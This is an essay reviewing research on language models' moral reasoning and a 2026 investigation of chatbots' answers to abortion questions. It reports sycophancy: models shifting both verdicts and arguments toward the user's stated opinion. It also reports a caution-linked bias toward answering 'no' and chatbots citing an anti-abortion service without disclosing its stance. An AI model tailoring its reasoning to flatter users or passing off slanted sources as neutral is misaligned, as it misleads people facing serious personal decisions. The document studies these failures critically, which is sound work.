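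## Controlled tests of moral reasoning in language models

Researchers can check a model's arithmetic against an answer key, but no answer key on abortion would satisfy both sides. If they used the majority view among philosophers, they would mark Lee and George wrong. There may still be a correct answer, but researchers who build a test around a particular answer are taking a side in the dispute.

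Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral abilities of language models. They found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or of people recruited online. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Combining people's answers does not help, because a group's majority views can contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent.

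Suppose one person thinks that the fetus is a person and that abortion is therefore wrong. Another also thinks the fetus is a person, but agrees with Thomson that abortion can be permissible anyway. A third thinks abortion would be wrong if the fetus were a person, but agrees with Warren that the fetus is not one. The group holds, by two votes to one in each case, that the fetus is a person, that abortion is wrong if the fetus is a person, and that abortion is not wrong.

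Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable, which is what we ask of each other. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. A researcher can check most of these qualities without deciding who is right about abortion.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) also want researchers to examine how models reach their verdicts. As UAB Reporter (2026) explains, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. Models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so they may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. One way to investigate it is to change morally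 irrelevant details of a case, then relevant ones, and see how the model's answers change.

### Changing the order, the pace and the user's opinion

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested moral reasoning with 200 dilemmas, each containing one reason for an act and one against it. Half were everyday problems, such as whether to buy cheap supplies for a charity event if workers in sweatshops made them. The other half were riskier choices that an AI agent might face. A script supplied the user's messages, and GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered freely.

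The script varied four things:

1. The reason for the act came either first or second.
2. The two reasons came either in one message or in separate messages.
3. The user gave no opinion, or said "I think I should" or "I think I should not".
4. The user added nothing, a relevant new fact or an irrelevant remark about something like the weather. Two more versions put the new fact or the remark in capital letters.

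This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 conversations for each dilemma and model, and 48,000 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched human raters' 86% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

| What changed | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark | Little or none |
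| Relevant new fact | Moved it by up to 0.66 points on average in the everyday dilemmas |
| Order of the two reasons | Reversed it in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model |
| One message or several | Reversed it in 10–24% of cases |
| User's stated opinion | Moved it towards the user by 0.04–0.13 points on average in three models, with no significant effect on Claude |

The order of the reasons made little difference when both came in the same message. When they came in separate messages, the later reason had more influence. If Beth mentioned her exhaustion first and her hopes for a child ten minutes later, she might get different advice than if she had mentioned them in the opposite order.

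Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Tennant and colleagues used the models' least random setting, but replies can still vary a little, and the researchers did not repeat the conversations because of the cost. A reversal can also be small, since a change from leaning slightly towards an act to leaning slightly against it counts as one. But random variation would not consistently favour the later reason, so the order effect is real even if the percentages are somewhat too high.

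The average effect of the user's opinion looks minor by comparison. A shift of 0.13 is 6.5% of the two-point scale, or about half the average distance between neighbouring points on the nine-point rating guide. But in single cases the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points, which is enough to turn a firm "do it" into a "don't".

Whether a user's opinion should count depends on the dilemma. A user's opinion is not evidence about whether sweatshop goods are acceptable. But if Beth says "I think I should continue", she may be telling the model that she has begun to commit herself, and that commitment matters on Chambers's account. If the experiment were adapted to pregnancy, it would need to separate what the woman believes about abortion in general from what she has decided about her own life.

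Resistance to new facts can also be hard to interpret. Claude changed its judgement least when the user supplied a new fact, especially in the AI-agent dilemmas when the fact favoured the act. This might be stubbornness, but in one everyday conversation, a hotel guest who had discovered abuses by the management added that guards would search everyone's devices before the ferry left in two hours, and suggested it was best to drop the idea of exposing the abuses. Claude answered, as a good human adviser might have, that staying safe for two hours and giving up for good were separate decisions.

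### Reasons that change with the verdict

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Earlier tests for sycophancy mostly checked whether a model changed its verdict. Tennant and colleagues describe a subtler failure, "moral deliberative sycophancy", in which the model also changes its reasons.

Suppose Beth tells a model she is inclined to end her pregnancy, and it replies with a careful version of Thomson's defence of abortion. If she had said she was inclined to continue, it would have replied with an equally careful version of Marquis's argument against abortion. Either reply would look like honest reasoning, and an expert who graded one on its own might give it full marks. Beth sees only one reply, and someone would have to compare the two conversations to see that the model's argument depends on the inclination she states.

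Tennant and colleagues had a language model flag passages that seemed to justify what the user already wanted. It flagged more passages in conversations where the user had given an opinion, most often in the reply immediately after that opinion. The models whose verdicts shifted most also produced more of these passages. One flagged passage seemed "designed to allow the user to proceed with a 'clear conscience'".

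This is some evidence, but not very strong, because it relies on a model's opinion about what counts as rationalising. A change of emphasis is also not always dishonest, since Thomson's and Marquis's arguments are both worth considering. But an adviser would help Beth most by raising considerations she has missed, and a model that picks its arguments to suit her opinion will tend to leave those out.

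It is also unclear whether the reasons a model gives have anything to do with how it reached its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers investigated this. Tennant and colleagues show that reasons and verdicts change together, which would happen if the reasons produced the verdict, the verdict produced the reasons, or the user's opinion produced both.

### Who tells the story and how the question is asked

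van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, started from 2,939 posts on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was to blame. They had a language model rewrite each post in eleven ways, and asked four older models to judge all the versions: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5. They also asked about the original posts three times each, to see how often a model disagreed with itself when nothing had changed.

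| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict, instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| Free advice instead of a choice from fixed labels | 55.0% |

The first row is a baseline for the others. Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking again, while retelling the story from another point of view changed about three times as many. The last three rows come from a much smaller sample, so they are less precise.

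Some of these changes were reasonable. Someone describing her own quarrel has an interest in how it sounds, so a reader may reasonably trust her account less than a neutral one. The rewriting also removed the forum's jargon, and that jargon might have prompted the models to judge as the forum's members do. But the order in which a model gives its explanation and verdict changes nothing about the quarrel.

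Persuasion sometimes backfired. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The models seem to have counted his confidence against him, whereas a sycophantic model would have agreed with him.

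When the models had to choose a label, they blamed the person telling the story 38% of the time. When they gave open-ended advice, the figure was 9%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. People who ask a chatbot about their lives rarely supply a list of labels, so a multiple-choice test could badly misrepresent the advice they get.

The problem also affected models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed. They often rechecked their conclusions while reasoning, but their verdicts were less stable on the dilemmas where they did so. This is probably because hard cases lead to both rechecking and unstable verdicts, as they do in people, not because rechecking causes the instability.

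*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a stronger preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. It also found that, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in context. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns held across different prompts and types of dilemma.

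A model like this might answer "no" when Beth asks "Should I end my pregnancy?" and "no" again when she asks "Should I continue it?". This is a fault, because no moral theory makes the right choice depend on how the question is phrased. Omission bias would probably favour continuing, because ending a pregnancy takes an action. It is less clear that this is a fault, because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They might say that the models were closer to the truth than the volunteers.

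According to 404 Media, the tendency to say "no" may come from the training companies use to make models behave well, rather than from the text the models first learned from. If so, a company that tried to make its model more cautious may have made the model's moral advice less coherent.

### How much consistency is worth

Suppose that each dilemma has exactly one correct answer, yes or no, and that a model reverses its answer in 22% of dilemmas when the order of the reasons changes. One of its two answers to each of those dilemmas is wrong, so at least 11% of all its answers are wrong and its accuracy is at most 89%. More generally, if a model reverses a fraction *f* of its answers between two versions of the dilemmas, its accuracy is at most 1 − *f*/2.

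This limit is useful because a researcher can calculate it without knowing any of the correct answers. But consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a model that never reverses itself could be right every time or wrong every time. A program would be perfectly consistent if it called every abortion wrong, called every abortion permissible, or always declined to answer.

The limit also depends on there being only one correct answer. Tennant and colleagues compare an inconsistent model to one that gives 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison fits verdicts about right and wrong, but the researchers measured advice about what to do. If Beth may permissibly continue or end her pregnancy, a model can recommend one today and the other tomorrow without contradicting itself about what is permissible. The advice is still bad if the only thing that changed was which reason she mentioned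 last.

People are inconsistent too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order they read them in. Neither Tennant and colleagues nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their dilemmas to people, so their results can't show that models are less consistent than people. Cheung and colleagues did compare the two, and found that the models they tested were less consistent.

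A less consistent adviser can still be the better one. Suppose a model gets 80% of cases right and wavers on the rest, while a friend gets half of all cases wrong but answers confidently and the same way each time. Beth would do better with the model, if she had some way to know it was more accurate. She can at least test its consistency by opening a new conversation and giving her reasons in the opposite order. She can't do that with her friend, who will remember what she said.

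### Grading the reasons

Researchers can try to grade the reasoning about a contested question even when it has no agreed answer. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each of 1,000 scenarios, these experts listed at least 20 criteria (23 on average) for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted them by importance. Another language model then checks the tested model's responses against these criteria.

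A list like this could favour one conclusion without anyone intending it. To check, Chiu and colleagues took 30 of the cases and asked some experts to argue well for one answer and others to argue well for the opposite. The two groups scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. So in principle, good essays by Lee and Warren could get the same mark.

The fourteen models in the study met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48% of those on explaining how conflicting considerations fit together. Skill at mathematics or programming did not predict a good score. Even the experts' good essays fell far short of full marks, which is a reason not to make too much of the low figure. The essays were only about 500 words long, and it is hard to satisfy 23 criteria in that space.

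Zhu and Lazar, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame the criteria. Chiu and colleagues had told the experts to describe what most good answers would include, but many criteria required a particular point in particular terms. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to find and rewrite these and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the changes. The revision altered 44% of the criteria in the 500 public cases, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

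Looser criteria are easier to meet, so the scores were bound to rise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models being graded. The result for Gemma 3 4B is more revealing, because this small model scored 89.0 on the new criteria, almost the same as GPT-5.4. It seems more likely that the test mostly rewards mentioning the right topics than that small models reason about ethics nearly as well as much larger ones. Zhu and Lazar say that their method cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

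Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested that kind of connection more directly. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories. In half the task, a model saw the premises and had to supply the conclusion, and in the other half it saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model listed was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it listed):

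F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. These scores are low partly because F1 falls when an answer includes wrong items alongside the right ones. If a model lists four possible conclusions and one is right, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4. Models often listed several conclusions. When Kierans and colleagues told them how many premises to look for, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and others improved by similar amounts.

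In another, more worrying follow-up, Kierans and colleagues removed the passage that contained the argument, and the models did about as well without it, sometimes better. The arguments were probably already in their training data. Any current model's training data will also include many summaries of Thomson's violinist argument, so a faithful summary is weak evidence that the model could apply the argument to a pregnancy unlike any in that data. Kierans and colleagues make the same point about new cases, and add that nobody yet knows how well people would do on their test.

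### What the tests leave out

In nearly all of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, the model receives a story in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. They found only one paper in which a model had to pick out the morally important details from a raw stream of information.

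Real requests for advice are untidy. Beth might ask about nausea, then about her rent, and mention in between that her partner will "go mad" if she keeps the baby. Noticing that remark could matter more than any view about the status of the fetus. In 2025, Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested models on cases closer to this. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally beat non-experts on tidy stories, but several did worse when irrelevant facts were mixed in with the relevant ones.

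Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Tennant and colleagues' reassuring result about irrelevant remarks that are easy to ignore, such as one about the weather, may therefore not extend to a conversation with someone who is frightened or upset.

A good adviser also knows when to ask a question before answering. Only three of the 69 papers tested this. Sensible questions for Beth would include how far along she is, whether she is safe at home and whether she wants a verdict at all.

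Haas and colleagues propose harder tests. They recommend that researchers write new cases that a model cannot have memorised, including some that look like a familiar problem but differ in a way that matters. Researchers should also ask each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Finally, researchers should vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

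Joshua May, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. Haas and colleagues accept that no test will remove moral disagreement between cultures, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for different cultures.

### Tests that ask about abortion

Several experiments have included abortion, mostly as one topic among many. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' ratings of moral issues with surveys from many countries. On the Pew Research Center's abortion question, where negative ratings mean unacceptable and positive ratings mean acceptable, the survey average was −0.405 and one model's average was 0.130. That model's ratings were also nearly identical, with a variance of 0.004, while the survey ratings varied widely, with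 a variance of 0.130.

This failure to predict opinion is not necessarily a bad moral judgement, but it would matter to a designer who planned to replace a survey with a model, or to a user in Nigeria who asked what her neighbours would think.

Other models decline to take a side. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes a reply in which Claude said it aimed to stay neutral on abortion and offered medical, legal and ethical information. If Claude always replied like this, it would be perfectly consistent and impossible to sway, but nobody would learn how it weighs the arguments.

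Models can also write for either side on request. For *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), Claude wrote headlines about abortion rights in several South Asian languages. Some described restrictions as a threat to women's health, and another described abortion as the murder of innocent lives. These headlines are examples of what Claude can write in those languages and aren't evidence of what it would advise.

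The language of the question may affect the advice too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire about moral values in six languages and found that each model's profile varied with the language. The researchers treat this result cautiously, and the questionnaire does not measure views on abortion. Still, a careful test would put Beth's question to each model in several languages and check whether the answers match.

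It would also need to use current models. The newest models Tennant and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2026, and those van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested are older. Companies have released newer models since, and these could score better or worse.

Deciding which facts should change the answer would be harder than updating the models. Suppose a researcher changes a story so that the pregnancy results from rape instead of failed contraception. The change can matter a great deal on Thomson's view, but not on Warren's or on Lee and George's. A model that gives the same verdict in both stories might be following Warren's view or Lee and George's, or it might be ignoring the rape.

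A researcher can test whether a model relies on its stated reasons by changing the case so that they no longer apply. If the stated reason for permitting abortion is that the woman never agreed to the use of her body, the researcher can ask about a woman who did agree. If the stated reason against abortion is that the fetus would lose a valuable future, the researcher can ask about a fetus with a condition that will kill it before birth. A model that gives the same verdict in both versions of a case needs to supply another reason, and if it can't, it probably wasn't relying on the first.

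## How deployed chatbots answer questions about abortion

The controlled tests mostly gave a model a finished story and asked what someone should do. A woman who has just found out she is pregnant may have other questions, such as how much an abortion hurts, what it costs and where to go. In 2026, journalists posed as pregnant women and asked four chatbots such questions. Their articles appeared in openDemocracy in Britain, netzpolitik.org in Germany and Guerre di Rete in Italy, and the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published a report.

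### The 2026 investigation

For *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026), journalists invented a 16-year-old, a 28-year-old on probation in a new job, and a mother in her late thirties who could not easily afford another child. Between February and the end of April, each character talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in English, German and Italian, for a total of 36 conversations. Each character asked seven questions, starting with an open request for help and going on to methods, pain, later fertility and cost. Three of the seven asked for other women's experiences. The journalists based the questions on common Google searches and typed them by hand, as an ordinary user would.

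The partners give different totals. Seven questions in each of 36 conversations make 252, but openDemocracy's article, which la diaria published in Spanish, gives 270, and Guerre di Rete's article, which Contropiano reposted, gives 188 answers. Follow-up questions and answers that the team left out might explain the difference, but the percentages below may not all be shares of the same total.

The team sorted the sources in each answer into five types: official bodies, charities, forums, private counselling sites, and organisations with a declared or easily recognisable ideology. No chatbot refused to answer, and none openly discouraged abortion. But the answers almost always listed abortion second or third, after keeping the child and adoption. Chernobylskaya says the answers offered adoption less often than the other two options, which may explain why abortion sometimes came second. She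 found the first answers sympathetic throughout and mostly accurate.

The journalists complained mainly about the chatbots' sources. All four chatbots linked to ProFemina or gave information from it. ProFemina is a counselling service that opposes abortion and is affiliated with Heartbeat International, an American network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Its founder, Aufiero, told the German parliament in *Stellungnahme zum Antrag „Versorgung bei Schwangerschaftsabbrüchen sichern“* (2026) that it is a non-profit company based in Bolzano, Italy. *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister* (Moore, 2026) quotes AlgorithmWatch's finding that at least a quarter of all queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website. ProFemina appeared in about 17% of responses by AlgorithmWatch's count and about 19% by Guerre di Rete's.

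The chatbots could describe ProFemina accurately, but in most conversations they never mentioned that it opposes abortion. When asked whether ProFemina was neutral, ChatGPT first said yes and then said it was not. Gemini linked to ProFemina five times in its conversation with the German 28-year-old, and later warned her that sites like it tend to publish one-sided stories of regret.

Simon Ostermann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, told the journalists that chatbots typically summarise the first results from a search engine. ProFemina's site is well made and uses sober language, so it doesn't trigger a filter. If he is right, chatbots could link to ProFemina without any bias in the models, and an equally well-made site campaigning for abortion rights would benefit in the same way.

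The chatbots also gave misleading information about counselling, which is a mistake on any moral view. A woman in Germany who wants an abortion normally needs a certificate showing that she has had counselling, and must then wait three days. Caritas, a Catholic welfare organisation, offers pregnancy counselling but stopped issuing these certificates in 2002, after Pope John Paul II demanded that it stop. The chatbots named Caritas in 11 of the 12 German conversations, alongside centres that do issue certificates, and in six they called it a recognised counselling centre. Someone who opposes abortion can recommend Caritas in good conscience, but a woman who asks how to get an abortion still needs to know that Caritas won't give her the certificate.

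### How far 36 conversations go

The team held only one conversation for each combination of chatbot, character and language. If a chatbot sent the Italian teenager to ProFemina but not the German one, the reason could be the language, the country or chance.

If the 188 answers were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 25% could easily have produced the 19% for ProFemina. They are not independent, as Gemini's five links in one conversation suggest, so the real uncertainty is larger. La diaria reports that ChatGPT used ProFemina most, followed by Grok, but nine conversations with each chatbot are too few to support a ranking. The Caritas result is firmer. Only one of the twelve German conversations left Caritas out, so every chatbot named it in at least two of its three.

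The rates also depend on which questions the team asked. According to AlgorithmWatch, requests for women's experiences led to the most problematic answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that ProFemina appeared in 35% of answers to the three questions about experiences and 7% of answers to the other four. The overall rate would be 19%, but a woman who asked only about pain and cost would see it in 7% of her answers.

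To show which way a chatbot leans, someone would have to count its links to organisations on both sides, not only the anti-abortion ones. The chatbots also drew on MSI Reproductive Choices, a charity that provides abortions in many countries. openDemocracy lists MSI among the real health services, but Lee and George would probably classify it as an organisation with an ideology.

The seven questions did not include whether abortion is wrong, so the investigation reveals little about how the chatbots would have answered that. It also could not measure whether such answers change any woman's decision.

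### Complaints from both sides

Advocacy groups in the United States have also tested chatbots. Campaign for Accountability (2025) queried five AI tools for a report on "abortion pill reversal", a disputed treatment meant to stop a medication abortion after the first pill. The group objects to Heartbeat International's helpline for the treatment, which it says may give women inaccurate health information. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, asked four chatbots what a crisis pregnancy centre is, and three recommended or cited Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. Students for Life of America (2026) complains that chatbots treat questions from opponents of abortion as biased and unscientific, and wants them to apply the same scepticism to the other side.

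These complaints are compatible with the journalists' findings, because the same chatbot can send one woman to ProFemina and another to an abortion provider. Women on Web's *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sent 431 clicks to the organisation's main website in 2024 and 8,623 in 2025. Requests for abortion pills from those visitors rose from 38 to 1,167. More than half of the clicks came from ten countries, most with highly restrictive abortion laws. The increase may reflect the growing use of ChatGPT for searching rather than a change in what it recommends.

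### Taking a side without giving a verdict

Suppose Beth asks two chatbots what she can do. The first tells her that she can keep the baby, choose adoption or have an abortion. It links to ProFemina and advises her to take her time. The second tells her that she can end the pregnancy or continue it, links to MSI and advises her to book early. Neither answer contains a false statement or a judgement that abortion is right or wrong. But the first could lead Beth to think that abortion is a last resort, and the second that it is routine.

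A chatbot that lists options has to put one first, and abortion usually comes near the end. This could reflect a preference for birth, but the model might also have copied the order from a health website. A chatbot could often avoid having to choose an order by asking whether the woman has already decided. Chernobylskaya interviewed Veronika, who had become pregnant at 26 and knew at once that she did not want to continue. ChatGPT began by congratulating Veronika when she asked it for information.

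Including an option on the list also implies that it belongs there. Lee and George would object to any list that includes abortion, because in their view such a list presents the killing of a human being as one choice among others. Someone who thinks abortion is plainly permissible might object to a chatbot that brings up adoption when a woman has asked only about an abortion. ChatGPT promised to help the Italian teenager without judging her. Many people would want to hear that, but it implies that others should not judge her decision, which some opponents of abortion would dispute.

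Sources can mislead even when the chatbot quotes them correctly. Veronika asked for German studies on whether women regret their abortions. One of the three sources ChatGPT gave her came from an anti-abortion network and took figures from another study out of context. ChatGPT then told her that most women feel guilt and shame afterwards. Guerre di Rete found that the chatbots took women's stories mainly from Reddit and personal blogs, and seemed to overstate how common regret is. People who write about their abortions online are not a random sample of those who have had one.

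A chatbot that exaggerates how often women feel regret or relief after an abortion can influence a woman's decision without discussing morality, because she may reasonably care how she is likely to feel afterwards. How often women regret abortions does not settle whether abortion is wrong, since people can regret permissible acts and feel fine about wrong ones.

### The argument in the European Parliament

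In October 2026, 68 members of the European Parliament sent the European Commission three written questions about the findings. InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026) reports that support came from left-wing and centre-left groups, members of the centrist Renew Europe and one member of the centre-right European People's Party. The 68 members asked whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok might pose a "systemic risk" under EU law, and what the Commission had done about AlgorithmWatch's report. They also asked how the Commission would make chatbots' information more reliable and limit foreign influence through chatbots.

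The case for action is that a frightened woman with little time may be unable to tell a health service from a campaign group. Two Irish members, Lynn Boylan and Kathleen Funchion, had already written to their health minister in September. Because the investigation did not cover Ireland, they asked the government to test whether chatbots direct Irish women to the health service's advice line. Boylan also wanted companies to be open about the sources behind their chatbots' answers.

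ADF International, a Christian legal organisation, called the parliamentary questions an attempt at censorship. Its European director, Adina Portaru, argued that chatbots should not be biased towards showing only content that favours abortion, because women would then not find out about pregnancy centres, doctors who oppose abortion or groups that give expectant mothers money. Andrea Trudden of Heartbeat International said that the people behind the initiative were simply unhappy that pregnancy centres appeared among the answers.

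As InfoVaticana describes them, the questions do not ask for a ban on links to ProFemina, so "censorship" overstates what the members have done so far. But it is reasonable to worry about what might follow, because a company threatened with regulation may find it easiest to remove all such links, including for women who want help to continue a pregnancy.

Labels would answer much of the members' complaint without removing anything, although the two sides would argue about the wording. MRC Free Speech America calls Planned Parenthood a "baby-killing organization", while Jessica, in *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia*, calls Heartbeat "extremist". A chatbot could instead use descriptions that neither ProFemina nor MSI could easily call unfair, saying that ProFemina belongs to a network whose stated mission is to help women make "pro-life" decisions and that MSI provides abortions.

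It is unclear how EU law applies to chatbots. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Commission was considering whether ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which would bring extra duties. ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold for that status. The question is difficult because a search engine returns links, whereas ChatGPT writes a single answer, and users who see only that answer have less chance to compare sources. A Commission spokeswoman neither promised nor ruled out action on chatbots' recommendations, and three questions still had no written answer in late October.

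### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on every side of a dispute. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and "generally not volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues". If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one.

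The constitution uses the ethics of abortion as an example of a question on which informed people disagree because their values differ. Claude should still state clear facts plainly, even when they are unwelcome, and avoid false balance. So Claude can decline to tell Beth whether abortion is wrong, but it should tell her that Caritas does not issue the certificate.

OpenAI took a similar approach in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. Under the heading "Assume an objective point of view", it told its models to describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so its current instructions may differ.

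Giving each view attention in proportion to its acceptance is a sensible rule for medical facts, but it is difficult to apply to abortion because someone must first decide whose acceptance counts. If the measure is acceptance among philosophers, a model should give most of its attention to the view that early abortion is permissible, but using acceptance in the user's country could reverse the proportions for a woman in Nigeria.

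Both companies' rules resemble the Andersons' rule that machines should not decide contested cases. But a rule about opinions does not cover every problem reported in the investigation, since a chatbot can give no opinion and still cite ProFemina without saying what kind of organisation it is.

KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones article about leaked company rules. The rules forbid Meta's chatbots to give users under 18 advice or opinions about sexual health, or information that helps them obtain an abortion. A Meta spokesperson disputes this account in Catholic World Report's *Meta blocks AI chatbot from discussing abortion with minors*, saying that the chatbots give teenagers facts about sexual health but no advice or opinions.

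Many parents would not want a chatbot to advise their child about abortion. But the leaked rules, if accurate, affect the choice to have an abortion more than the choice to continue a pregnancy, because a sixteen-year-old has to find out how to get an abortion, whereas she stays pregnant if she does nothing.

### Whether balance is a moral position

Some critics of neutrality argue that a balanced answer already takes a moral position. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used abortion as one example to distinguish admitting uncertainty ("I don't know whether abortion is wrong") from saying that there is no right answer, which is a moral claim and needs an argument. A chatbot that declines to share its opinion makes no such claim. If it tells Beth that there is no right or wrong answer, however, it contradicts Lee and George as well as Warren.

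Michael Sandel, who criticised Rawls's footnote on abortion, extends the argument with the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted national policy to be neutral about slavery and to let each territory decide. Lincoln replied that neutrality makes sense only to someone who does not think slavery is wrong. Sandel sees the same problem with abortion, since setting the moral question aside is much easier to justify if the fetus does not have full moral status.

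The comparison is a problem for Anthropic's test, because informed Americans disagreed about slavery in 1858, and a chatbot that followed the test then might have declined to give its opinion. A defender of the test could answer that many of those Americans were protecting their own interests or had never listened to enslaved people. But people on each side of the abortion debate say similar things about their opponents.

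Balance can still be the right policy for a chatbot. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellbeing, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Guerre di Rete. A columnist who takes a side on abortion is one voice among many, while a company that trained its chatbot to do so could influence millions of private conversations at once. That is a moral reason for restraint, so the critics are right that balance is not morally neutral. But people on both sides of the abortion debate can accept this reason, because neither side would want the other to control the chatbot.

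This reason is less persuasive to someone who is sure of the answer. If abortion is as wrong as killing an adult, a chatbot that sets out both sides fails to warn people about a grave wrong. If early abortion is plainly permissible, the same chatbot may leave a woman feeling guilty for no reason.

### Values in real conversations

A model may not follow the rules its company has written for it. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied 700,000 anonymised conversations between Claude and real users from one week in February 2025. They kept about 308,000 in which Claude's answer involved some judgement and not only facts. Another Claude model then identified the values expressed in Claude's answers, such as "clarity" or "healthy boundaries", and how Claude responded to the values that users expressed.

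The researchers found 3,307 values. The most common, including helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, concerned how to be a good assistant rather than how to live. Others depended on the subject. Claude often appealed to healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and to historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. It strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of the conversations, reframed them in about 7% and strongly resisted them in 3%.

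Supporting a user's values can be good advice or flattery. A considerate adviser would talk differently to a woman who says her independence matters most to her and one who says her faith does, but so would an adviser who only wanted to please them. The study's percentages don't distinguish good advice from flattery. A Claude model also assigned the labels, so it might have failed to detect a tendency it shared with the model it was evaluating. The main results concern broad kinds of conversation, not abortion, and the models studied are now old.

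A company could still use the method to answer questions that the journalists could not. It could count how often its chatbot links to ProFemina, MSI or a national health service in real conversations about pregnancy, and how often it tells users who runs each one. It could also check whether the order in which the chatbot lists options changes with the user's language or apparent age. It would have to protect the women's privacy, especially in countries where abortion is a crime.
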